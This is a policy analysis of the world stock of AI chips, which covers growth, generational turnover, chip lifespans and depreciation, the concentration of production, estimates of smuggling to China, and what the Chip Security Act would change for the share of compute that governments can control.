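Epoch AI's later series, published in January 2026, uses company accounts instead of the cluster database. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 and $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI splits each quarter's revenue among chip models based on the company's remarks to investors, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. For example, about $23 billion of B300 sales in the third quarter of 2025, at roughly $43,000 each, comes to 541,000 chips. Each B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, which gives 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

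Google's chips are harder to count because Google publishes neither their number nor their price. Broadcom supplies the chips, so Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google and divides that by an estimated price per chip. It bases the price on the cost of the parts and a Broadcom profit margin of around 60%. This gives about $12,000 for the TPUv7, while outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000. At $8,000, the same revenue would correspond to 50% more chips.

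Two companies have given figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips by that October, excluding China. Epoch AI's model, whose Hopper prices already reflected this disclosure, gave 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. These estimates are close, but they make the stock look slightly older than it was. Using Huang's numbers instead would raise Blackwell's share of Nvidia's computing power at that date from about 56% to 62%.

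Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon then reported 1.4 million. The difference was equivalent to about 0.7 million H100s, or about 5% of the world total at the time, so even a large error about one of the smaller chip designers does not change the estimated total much. Epoch AI also leaves out some chips, including those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and thinks the omitted chips make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

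### Steady growth in the stock, uneven growth in sales

Epoch AI estimates from these figures that quarterly sales have grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a wide 90% range of 2.7-fold to 4.1-fold.

The data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, so some of the apparent growth that year comes from counting them for the first time. Epoch AI puts the missing designers at less than 10% of production at the start of that year and expects little effect on the trend, but in its own quarterly table these three companies account for about 25% of the computing power sold in the first quarter of 2024. The 3.3 figure still holds, because a trend fitted to Nvidia's complete quarters alone gives the same rate. But rounded figures imply that the world stock grew nearly fourfold in 2024, which is probably too high.

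Nvidia has the longest record, so it is the best company for comparing sales with the stock. It shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip sales by company. The older Nvidia study has a figure for chips sold before 2022. The growth rates below combine these two figures with Epoch AI's quarterly estimates and ignore retirements.

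| Year | Growth in Nvidia's fourth-quarter sales on a year earlier | Growth in all Nvidia computing power sold to date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.8-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 2024 | 2.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 2025 | 2.4-fold | 2.7-fold |

The stock of AI compute grew at nearly the same pace throughout, even though sales growth more than halved after 2023. Sales started 2023 from a low base and rose over the year, so they added less to the stock than a full year of sixfold sales would have. By the time sales growth slowed, each year's sales were already large compared with everything sold before.

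The 2023 figure for the stock is the least certain in the table. The older study's estimate of Nvidia's Ampere capacity for the first nine months of 2022 is more than twice the newer series' estimate, so the older study may also have overcounted earlier chips. If the true pre-2022 total was half what it estimated, the stock grew 3.3-fold in 2023, but the figures for later years would hardly change.

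Epoch AI estimates that the world stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. It grew a little faster than the stock of Nvidia compute, as one would expect when Google and Amazon were quickly expanding their own chip programmes.

Growth in the world's quarterly sales fits the same pattern, slowing from roughly sixfold a year in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In October 2026 Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but recorded no revenue from it in the quarter that ended in July.

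Individual companies' shipments are much less regular than the overall trend. Voronoi's chart puts Google at 976,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter. Nearly all of Google's growth since late 2025 therefore came in a single quarter. The number of chips rose by only about 65% that quarter, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. Two or three quarters of data are too few to establish a lasting change in the world's growth rate.

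### The current size of the stock

The January 2026 total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Those chips alone could draw over 10 gigawatts, which Epoch AI puts at about twice New York City's average consumption. Much of the data stopped in October 2025, and the estimate for the end of that year later rose to about 20 million.

The best figure for the stock of AI compute in mid-2026 is about 31 million H100-equivalents. Companies had sold an estimated 12 million by mid-2025, and Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew 2.6-fold over the following year. If chips take three months to install, around 25 million of the 31 million were running by mid-2026.

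If sales since then follow the 2.5-fold trend, the total should pass 50 million around the end of 2026, though an early or late start for Rubin could shift it by several million. Chips sold in 2026 would still add up to more than all the AI chips sold before.

### Turnover by chip generation

The table shows how older chips' share of Nvidia's installed computing power shrinks as new generations arrive. The older study divides that computing power among Volta, which first appears in its data in 2017, Ampere, which followed in 2020, and Hopper.

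| Quarter | Volta | Ampere | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2020 | 95% | 3% | none |
| Third quarter of 2021 | 41% | 59% | none |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 12% | 87% | none |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% |

Between early 2023 and the end of 2024, Hopper's share of Nvidia's total compute rose from 3% to 77%, while Ampere's fell from 87% to 21%. The total grew about 4.6-fold over those two years, so the turnover formula predicts that new chips would make up 1 − 1/4.6, or 78%. The formula fits the previous change of generation equally well. Between the third quarters of 2020 and 2022, the total grew about 6.6-fold, for which the formula predicts 85%, and Ampere's share reached 85%.

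These matches test whether a chip's generation is a good guide to when Nvidia sold it, since the formula itself is only arithmetic and must hold if the totals are right. For Hopper, the close agreement was partly luck, because both figures were too low by about the same amount. The simple version of the formula ignored old chips that had failed, and the generation count left out Ampere chips that Nvidia sold after 2022. Those Ampere chips made up about 4% of the total at the end of 2024, and adding them to Hopper's 77% brings the share of new chips to 81%. The formula also gives 81% once it allows for the failures.

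The newer sales figures suggest somewhat faster turnover. Their total for Nvidia at the end of 2024 is within a few percent of the older study's, but they imply a smaller total at the end of 2022. By the newer figures, the stock grew more than sixfold over those two years, and chips added in that time made up about 84% of the stock at the end of 2024.

### Blackwell

For Blackwell, measuring turnover by chip generation gave a lower figure than measuring it by date of sale. Nvidia shipped the first Blackwell chips in the last quarter of 2024. After a year of sales, at the end of September 2025, Blackwell made up 54% of all the Nvidia computing power sold since the start of 2022, while chips of every kind sold during that year made up 68%. Nearly all of the 14-point difference came from Hopper chips, which Nvidia was still selling in large numbers while Blackwell production grew.

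If a government had required a security feature on every Nvidia chip sold from October 2024, 68% of the computing power would have carried it after a year. If Nvidia had built the feature only into Blackwell chips, the figure would have been 54%. Waiting for a new design therefore continues to slow the feature's spread after the design reaches the market, until production of the older chips ends.

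The gap was smaller at Google, which tends to switch production from one chip to the next with little overlap. About 77% of the computing power in the TPUs Google had received since late 2022 arrived in the year to September 2025. The two newest models, the TPUv6e and TPUv7, made up 71% of the total.

Nvidia's sales shifted to newer chips much faster than the total stock of its chips did. Hopper provided nearly all the computing power Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2024, but only about 5% a year later. By then the B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, accounted for more than half. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the H100's share of Nvidia's AI revenue had dropped below 10%.

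By the end of 2025, Blackwell probably made up just over 60% of the stock of Nvidia compute. Epoch AI has not published a later breakdown by generation in the same form. Blackwell's share would have reached about three-quarters by mid-2026 if Nvidia's total kept pace with the world's 2.6-fold growth over the preceding year and nearly everything Nvidia sold after October 2025 was Blackwell. Rubin contributed almost nothing at that point.

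Each generation has also lost its majority sooner than the one before. Volta fell below half of Nvidia's installed computing power about four and a half years after it first appeared in the data, and Ampere did so after a little under four years. Hopper fell below half of the computing power Nvidia had sold about three years after its first shipments. These are only three cases, and the timing depends heavily on when Nvidia releases a successor, but the older rule of thumb of four years now looks too long.

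### How the choice of unit changes the result

All these shares are based on computing speed. Blackwell is much less dominant when measured by cost or power use, because each Blackwell chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, but its cost and power use are less than two and a half times as high.

| Way of counting | Blackwell's share of Nvidia AI chips sold from 2022 to September 2025 |
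|---|---|
| Number of chips | 25% |
| Approximate purchase cost | 39% |
| Maximum power draw | 41% |
| 8-bit computing speed | 54% |

The H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules, is a more extreme case. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million of them, 16% of its AI chips over the period, but they provided only 2% of the computing speed. Choosing between counting chips and measuring computing power also affects comparisons between companies. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025, but over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity.

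These measures suit different questions. Computing speed is the natural measure of who could train the largest models, though it understates the shift to new chips for some work, such as running AI agents. The number of chips matters more for inspections or a registry, since an old chip takes as much effort to find and record as a new one. Chips sold in the year to September 2025 made up 68% of Nvidia's computing power but only 49% of its chips. A government that had begun registering new Nvidia chips at the start of that year would have covered more than two-thirds of the computing power by the end, but would still have had over half of the chips left to trace.

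## How long does an installed AI chip stay useful?

The turnover formula depends on the rate at which old chips drop out of use. Published estimates of a chip's life run from two years to more than nine, partly because people measure different kinds of life, which can end years apart. A chip's physical life ends when it fails permanently. Its economic life ends when running it costs more than it earns, counting as a cost what a newer chip could earn with the same power and space. Its accounting life ends when the owner has written off the purchase price.

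### How often chips fail

Most published failure records count interrupted jobs, and many interruptions don't permanently damage the chip. When thousands of chips train one model, a fault in one can stop them all, so operators log every stoppage. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such faults, cites 19 large jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures. It also cites a study of 256 chips in which a restart resolved 73% of failures.

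Meta's records cover some of the largest clusters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, or about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers for a recurring job on about 32,000 chips, but does not give the period. Its list of causes implies that faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the job about three times a year for every 100 chips, or five times if connection faults are included, though only some of those involved the chips. Both figures overstate how many chips died, because the same server can fail repeatedly. For example, seven servers caused all 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations.

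Failure rates also vary between clusters of the same design. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) followed 24,000 A100s in two Meta clusters for 11 months. One cluster had 6.5 failures a day per 1,000 servers and the other had 2.3. Staff replaced chips about three times as often in the first cluster, and Kokolis and colleagues suspect that its workloads were harder on the chips.

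*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 chips. Its 848 Nvidia Ampere chips logged 63,253 errors, but a single chip produced 99% of the most common type. Only six of the 848 had a memory error that the chip could not correct itself. But Delta's A100s were busy only about half the time, so chips in commercial use may wear faster.

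The longest record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran 18,688 Nvidia chips from 2012 to 2019. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses Titan's record to put the average time to failure at 2.8 years, and so assumes that computing capacity depreciates at a rate of 0.3 a year. That looks much too fast. At that rate, about 60% of chips would fail within three years, but in the Titan data that *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses, only 4,220 of 19,319 chips (22%) ever had a recorded failure. The 2.8 years may be closer to the typical age at failure of the chips that did fail. If 22% of chips failed, the failure rate was about 4% to 8% a year, depending on whether the average chip was in service for six years or three.

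Cooling made a large difference. Titan blew cold air up from the bottom of each cabinet, and chips near the top failed more often. According to Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, more than 95% of the chips in the coolest third of the cabinet survived three years. Six-year survival in that third ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on the chip's position.

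Epoch AI estimates a lifespan of three to six years from failure data on the Titan supercomputer and the Llama 3 training run. It used a mean time between failures of 2.9 years for Titan's chips. The Llama 3 run had 268 chip-related failures in 54 days, or one failure for every nine years of a chip's operation. Epoch AI's default of five years is roughly the geometric mean of the two figures. Epoch AI calls both figures lower bounds because a failure doesn't necessarily destroy the chip. Three to six years is therefore probably too short for a chip's physical life, though it may be reasonable for its economic life.

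Some critics of the AI industry say chips in heavy use last "three years at the most". Goedecke traced this claim to an anonymous Google employee, apparently speaking in a paid interview for investors. But long lives are unproven for the newest chips, which draw more power than Titan's did. *Leto* cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as A100s. The oldest H100s are also only about four years old.

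### When a working chip is worth replacing

Oak Ridge shut down its Titan supercomputer while it still worked because, as Goedecke explains, the laboratory got more from spending its money and maintenance effort on a newer machine, Summit. Owners of AI chips face the same choice between keeping working hardware and replacing it, and the better option depends on which resources they are short of.

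The table uses server power figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) to compare what one megawatt of server power can run. The GB200 is a Blackwell chip.

| Chip | Server power per chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips per megawatt | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 813 watts | 0.32 | 1,230 | 390 |
| H100 (2022) | 1,275 watts | 1.0 | 780 | 780 |
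| GB200 (2024) | 1,833 watts | 2.5 | 550 | 1,380 |

Suppose the owner of a one-megawatt site full of A100s cannot get any more power. Replacing them with GB200s would raise the site's computing speed about 3.6-fold, so keeping the A100s means giving up most of what the site could produce, even though they still work. The value of the extra output would have to cover the cost of the new chips, about $20 million at roughly $37,000 each. If the site is limited by the number of chips it can hold rather than by power, the case for replacement is stronger, because one GB200 has the rated speed of eight A100s.

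An owner with spare power who cannot buy GB200s would keep an A100 running, because switching it off would save little more than its electricity and upkeep. With cooling and other overheads, an A100 needs 1 to 1.6 kilowatts, which costs 10 to 16 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. In December 2025, it rented for more than $1 an hour, according to *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

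### The dispute over depreciation

Large cloud companies write off their AI servers over five to six years, according to *GPU Depreciation*, an unsigned compilation of evidence. In 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half. The choice has a large effect on reported profits, because a $34,000 chip adds about $5,700 a year to expenses if it is written off over six years, but $11,300 a year if it is written off over three.

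In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry called stretching depreciation schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). According to SpaceDaily, Burry and Kshirsagar, a technology-policy researcher at Princeton, put the realistic life of an AI chip at two or three years. Nvidia defended a life of four to six years, saying it matches real-world use.

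Nvidia's side of the argument relies on old chips moving to less demanding work. theCUBE Research describes a chip that trains large models for its first two years, answers users' requests for the next two, and spends years five and six on jobs that can wait, such as processing documents in bulk. Princeton CITP accepts the logic but doubts that there is enough demand for all the chips that will move out of training. Enough demand should have kept rents up, but H100 rents had fallen 70%, from a peak of over $8 an hour to around $2.50.

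That fall in rents makes it harder to recover the price of an H100, but it is weak evidence that owners will soon switch H100s off. On the same assumptions as for the A100, electricity for an H100 costs roughly 16 to 25 cents an hour, so even a rent of $2.10 an hour covers it at least eight times over. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much computing per dollar as its P100 did in 2016, an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year. If rents fell at the matching rate, by a third a year, an H100's rent would still cover its electricity for about five more years. Staff, repairs and the value of scarce power would shorten that period.

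SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. Some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some renewals ran through 2028, when the first H100s will be about six years old. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for just 64 Hopper chips, half had none left. Later in 2026, Digital Citizen reported that H100 rents were approaching $3 an hour and that A100 rents were also rising.

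A100s were also still in heavy use. In February 2026, more than five and a half years after Nvidia started shipping them, the head of Amazon's cloud business, Matt Garman, said that the business had never retired an A100 server and that all of them were sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026). Google says some of its own chips were running at full utilisation after eight years. Both companies have a commercial interest in long lifetimes, but Amazon could hardly have sold out of A100s if they were worthless after three years.

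So far the evidence favours the longer periods, but it was gathered during a shortage. MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* argues that without AI coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, rents for older chips would be much lower in 2026, and that nobody knows whether equally popular uses will keep appearing. If demand weakened while chip factories kept expanding, Burry's estimate of two or three years could still prove right for many owners.

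### Buyers who cannot easily replace their chips

Companies targeted by export controls are in the position of the owner with spare power and no GB200s. An American cloud company compares its old chips with the best new ones on the market, but a Chinese company has to compare its old chips with whatever it can legally buy, or with smuggled chips, which put its money at risk.

In 2024 and 2025, several of the alternatives available to Chinese companies were no faster than an A100. Nvidia's H20 has more memory than the A100 but less than half its rated 8-bit speed. The Siyuan 590, from the Chinese designer Cambricon, has about 80% of the A100's speed, and Huawei's Ascend 910B roughly matches it. A Chinese company that bought A100s before October 2022 would have gained little or no speed by replacing them with any of these chips, so it would have done better to run the new chips alongside the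 old ones.

However, restricted owners may find broken chips harder to repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that hardware in its AI clusters fails at a rate of 2% to 5% a month and that many failures need repair by the vendor. An owner supplied by smugglers cannot easily send a chip back to Nvidia, so some faults that would be temporary elsewhere become permanent, though the owner can still take parts from dead machines. Restrictions may thus shorten a chip's physical life. They probably lengthen its economic life by more, because relatively few chips fail for good each year.

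Companies that can buy new chips freely own most of the world's stock, so the world average for chip lifetime mainly reflects how long those companies keep their chips. Direct figures for Chinese owners are lacking. Epoch AI includes A100s sold before the controls in its estimate of China's Nvidia chips, but the estimate is based on sales, not on how many chips are still running. The share still running could be much higher in China than the world average suggests. If chips last five years on average and go out of use at a constant rate, 37% are still in use after five years, compared with 78% if owners retire nothing and 5% of the remaining chips fail each year. In that case, an estimate based on the world average would miss more than half of the surviving pre-control chips in China.

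### Which lifetime belongs in the turnover calculation

The calculation concerns the usable stock, so it should use a chip's economic life, or its physical life if the chip fails first. It should not use the accounting life, because a company that changes its depreciation period from six years to four still has the same chips. For restricted buyers, the best simple assumption is that chips stay in use until they fail.

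The table shows how long new chips take to make up 90% of the stock, assuming a constant retirement rate and fixed growth in the stock.

| Growth of the stock per year | Average life of 3 years | Average life of 6 years | Failures only, at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 1.5 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 2.3-fold | 2.0 years | 2.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 1.5-fold | 3.1 years | 4.0 years | 5.1 years |
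| 1.2-fold | 4.5 years | 6.6 years | 9.9 years |

At 3.3-fold growth, the dispute about chip lifetimes changes the wait by about four months. At 1.2-fold growth, it changes the wait by more than five years, and the length of the wait depends on why growth is slow. If factories cannot make enough chips, owners will keep their old ones, and the wait will be close to ten years. If demand for computing weakens, rents will fall and owners will retire old chips sooner, which could cut the wait to less than half that.

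## What share of new AI chips can the controlling states govern?

The share of new chips in the stock overstates the controllable share, because some new chips come from factories outside the control and others leak. Allowing for both gaps:

controllable share = (share of the stock made since the control began) × (share of production under the controlling states) × (1 − leakage)

The last two terms depend on who makes the chips and how many of them smugglers divert.

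### Who controls production?

A few companies in the United States and allied countries carry out the main steps in making a leading AI chip. Koopmanschap and Barten name the companies that handle the four manufacturing steps, and Epoch AI's sales estimates cover the design step.

| Step | Who dominates it | Home of the companies |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
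| Advanced logic fabrication | TSMC, with almost all output | Taiwan |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and the United States |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with no rival of similar scale or yield | Taiwan |
| Chip design | Nvidia, with about two-thirds of AI computing capacity sold | United States |

TSMC's packaging plants give the strongest control over new chips, because most leading AI chips are finished at these few sites and can be counted there. ASML's monopoly is more complete, but it gives control over rivals' future factories and doesn't affect where TSMC's chips go. Built-in security features also require the chip designers' cooperation, because the designers write the firmware.

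Even a dominant supplier can lose track of its customers. TSMC made some of the silicon in Huawei's Ascend chips, and in 2025 US authorities were investigating how that happened.

Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, is the best guide to production outside the controlling states. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, measured by computing power. If Nvidia supplies two-thirds of the world's new capacity, Huawei supplies under 3%. If China's other designers together supply half as much as Huawei, the controlling states would account for about 96% of production.

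### How many chips do smugglers divert?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, though the true number could be between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In the first, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on to China. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy large volumes from server makers, and divert part of each order. CNAS also found 132 Chinese online listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it considered these data patchy and probably unreliable.

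Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers a longer period and counts H100-equivalents. Its median estimate is 660,000 smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two calculations:

- **Diversion.** Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts these for errors and for chips that may never have reached China, then scales them up for smuggling that nobody detected. It assumes that about a quarter comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives 530,000.
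- **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each moving between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This gives 700,000.

The two results are close, but this is weak confirmation because each has a range spanning about a factor of nine or ten.

Two cases account for about 90% of the alleged total. In the larger one, US prosecutors say that employees of the server maker Supermicro sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that was sending them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly place only $510 million worth in China, but they also say that most of the servers went there, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them arrived.

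The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI gave this case less weight because it had only press reports to go on. In December 2026, Scripps News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reported that prosecutors had since indicted a Chinese electronics executive, accusing him of conspiring to divert servers to China on Megaspeed's behalf. Neither set of allegations has yet been proven in court.

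Trade statistics provide a separate check on the scale of smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Shipping records that explicitly mention restricted chips account for far less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 such shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia from 2023 to 2025, together worth $13.4 million.

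The highest estimate, from SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), is that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Assuming that figure refers to server power, it equals about 1.2 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s, or 2.1 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, so both figures could be right.

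Nanos and colleagues note that China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Much of that gap could be bookkeeping, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it shipped them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Their price data is stronger evidence, because servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which is typical of AI servers and far too much for ordinary ones.

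Nanos and colleagues count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, that would buy 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Epoch AI estimates were smuggled in total by the end of 2025. But some of the trade may be legal, since the United States still allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

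The estimates use different units and periods:

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 H100-equivalents | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | 189,000 to 1.3 million |
| Nanos and colleagues | Reported in December 2026 | 1.5 gigawatts, or roughly 1.2 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents | The gigawatt figure is a minimum |

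CNAS assumed that about a third of the chips were older A100s, so its figure represents less computing power than it appears to beside the others. Epoch AI converts it to about 103,000 H100-equivalents.

### Leakage as a share of production

On Epoch AI's central figures, smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, but production grew almost as fast, so the smuggled share of newly installed compute rose only from about 3.2% to 3.6%. The range for 2025 is 1.4% to nearly 10%. If the world stock reaches about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, the SemiAnalysis figure would be 2% to 4% of it.

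These percentages are low partly because most AI chips go to the United States, where export controls do not apply. According to Epoch AI, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there. Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's compute, but roughly an eighth of the compute outside the United States and perhaps a third of China's.

The smuggling estimates also exclude remote access to chips abroad, which Chinese companies could generally rent without breaking US rules during the period Epoch AI studied. If a control is meant to deny China the use of compute as well as the hardware, its leakage is higher than these estimates.

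### A worked example

Suppose a control began three years ago. The low case assumes slow growth in the stock, a larger Chinese share of production than today's, and smuggling near the top of the estimated range. The high case assumes the opposite.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of the stock per year | 1.5-fold | 2.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Share of the stock made since the control began | 70% | 92% | 97% |
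| Share of production under the controlling states | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| Leakage | 10% | 3.5% | 1.5% |
| **Controllable share** | **57%** | **85%** | **94%** |

The middle result is 0.92 × 0.96 × 0.965, or 85%. Ending smuggling would raise it only to 88%. The stock's growth rate matters more, because if the stock grew 1.5-fold a year and nothing else changed, the result would fall to 65%.

On these figures, the controlling states would hold most of the world's compute after three years, even in the low case. But a chip can count towards the controllable share even if no government knows where it is or could stop its owner from misusing it.

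### Why control weakens after the sale

Once a chip has been sold, the government has to rely on the buyer, any later buyer, and the country where the chip sits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that export controls depend on governments being able to check how a chip is used, detect diversion through third countries, and prevent remote access. The controls do not themselves give governments these abilities.

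Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). This cut off new deliveries from Nvidia but could not recover the roughly 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count.

The threat of losing future supplies deters shell companies even less, because they exist only to make a few purchases. Erich Grunewald, interviewed in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, describes how such companies import chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear. Chinese law does not forbid reselling the chips once they arrive.

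Enforcement is also poorly funded. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security had about $55 million a year to enforce all export controls.

### How much of the stock can anyone trace?

Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips are traceable to an owner, but only 15% are in identified facilities. These figures come from Epoch AI and are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not individual chips. The 20.2 million total matches Epoch AI's estimate of all computing capacity sold by the end of 2025. A count of individual chips would also give China more than the 1.12 million they attribute to it, because Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s for the Chinese market.

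Named owners outside China hold 78% of computing power, Chinese companies hold 6%, and smaller or unknown owners hold 17%. The share of physical chips with a known owner could be quite different.

"Traceable" also overstates what Epoch AI did. Its *AI Chip Owners* divides estimated sales among companies using their disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It can be used to estimate how much computing power Microsoft owns, for example, but not to identify the chips or locate them. Its Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, so these must be counted under other owners, probably mostly the small and unknown ones.

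The figure for identified facilities is low largely because Epoch AI looked only for big data centers, using permits, company documents and satellite images. A government with inspectors and legal powers could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work on ownership would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. They also warn that a careful owner might manage to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

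### What would the Chip Security Act change?

The Chip Security Act would let the US government check on exported chips after the sale. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder. On December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to let Congress add the act and two related bills to the annual defense bill. According to Faisal, Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act now has a good chance of becoming law.

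The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists location trackers, on-site audits and legal attestations as possible security mechanisms. The Commerce Department would choose among them, so the act would not necessarily put anything new inside a chip. The budget office expects the extra work to require ten more staff, at a cost of $12 million through 2031.

The committee's version also gives the department a long time to act. Rehman notes that the first mechanisms would be due one year after the act became law, up from 180 days in the original bill. The department would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them, but it could decide not to require any. The department could also keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory because it could later help governments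 verify a treaty.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia had privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

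Location checks that time a signal to and from the chip could start fairly soon, because recent Nvidia chips already have much of what the checks require. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that a rollout could take as little as six months and that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million. The system would also need 100 to 500 trusted servers around the world, at about $25,000 a year each. Cheating is possible but hard to hide, because an owner who delayed the chip's reply would make its possible location suspiciously broad, as Mulligan (2025) explains in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

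If the act passes in December 2026 and the department uses all the time allowed, the first mechanisms would start in December 2027 and stronger ones around the end of 2030. Suppose the stock of chips outside the United States grows as fast as the world stock, 2.3-fold a year, and the department applies each requirement only to newly exported chips. The first mechanisms would then cover most exported computing power by October 2028 and 90% of it by autumn 2030. The stronger ones would reach the same levels in late 2031 and autumn 2033.

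The act does not apply to chips installed in the United States, so it would leave out most of the world's AI compute even if it covered every export. If the United States keeps 72% of compute and other countries 28%, the act could reach at most about a quarter of new compute, because some of that 28% comes from chips China makes itself. Nvidia might put the same firmware on every chip it sells, but American owners would not have to use it.

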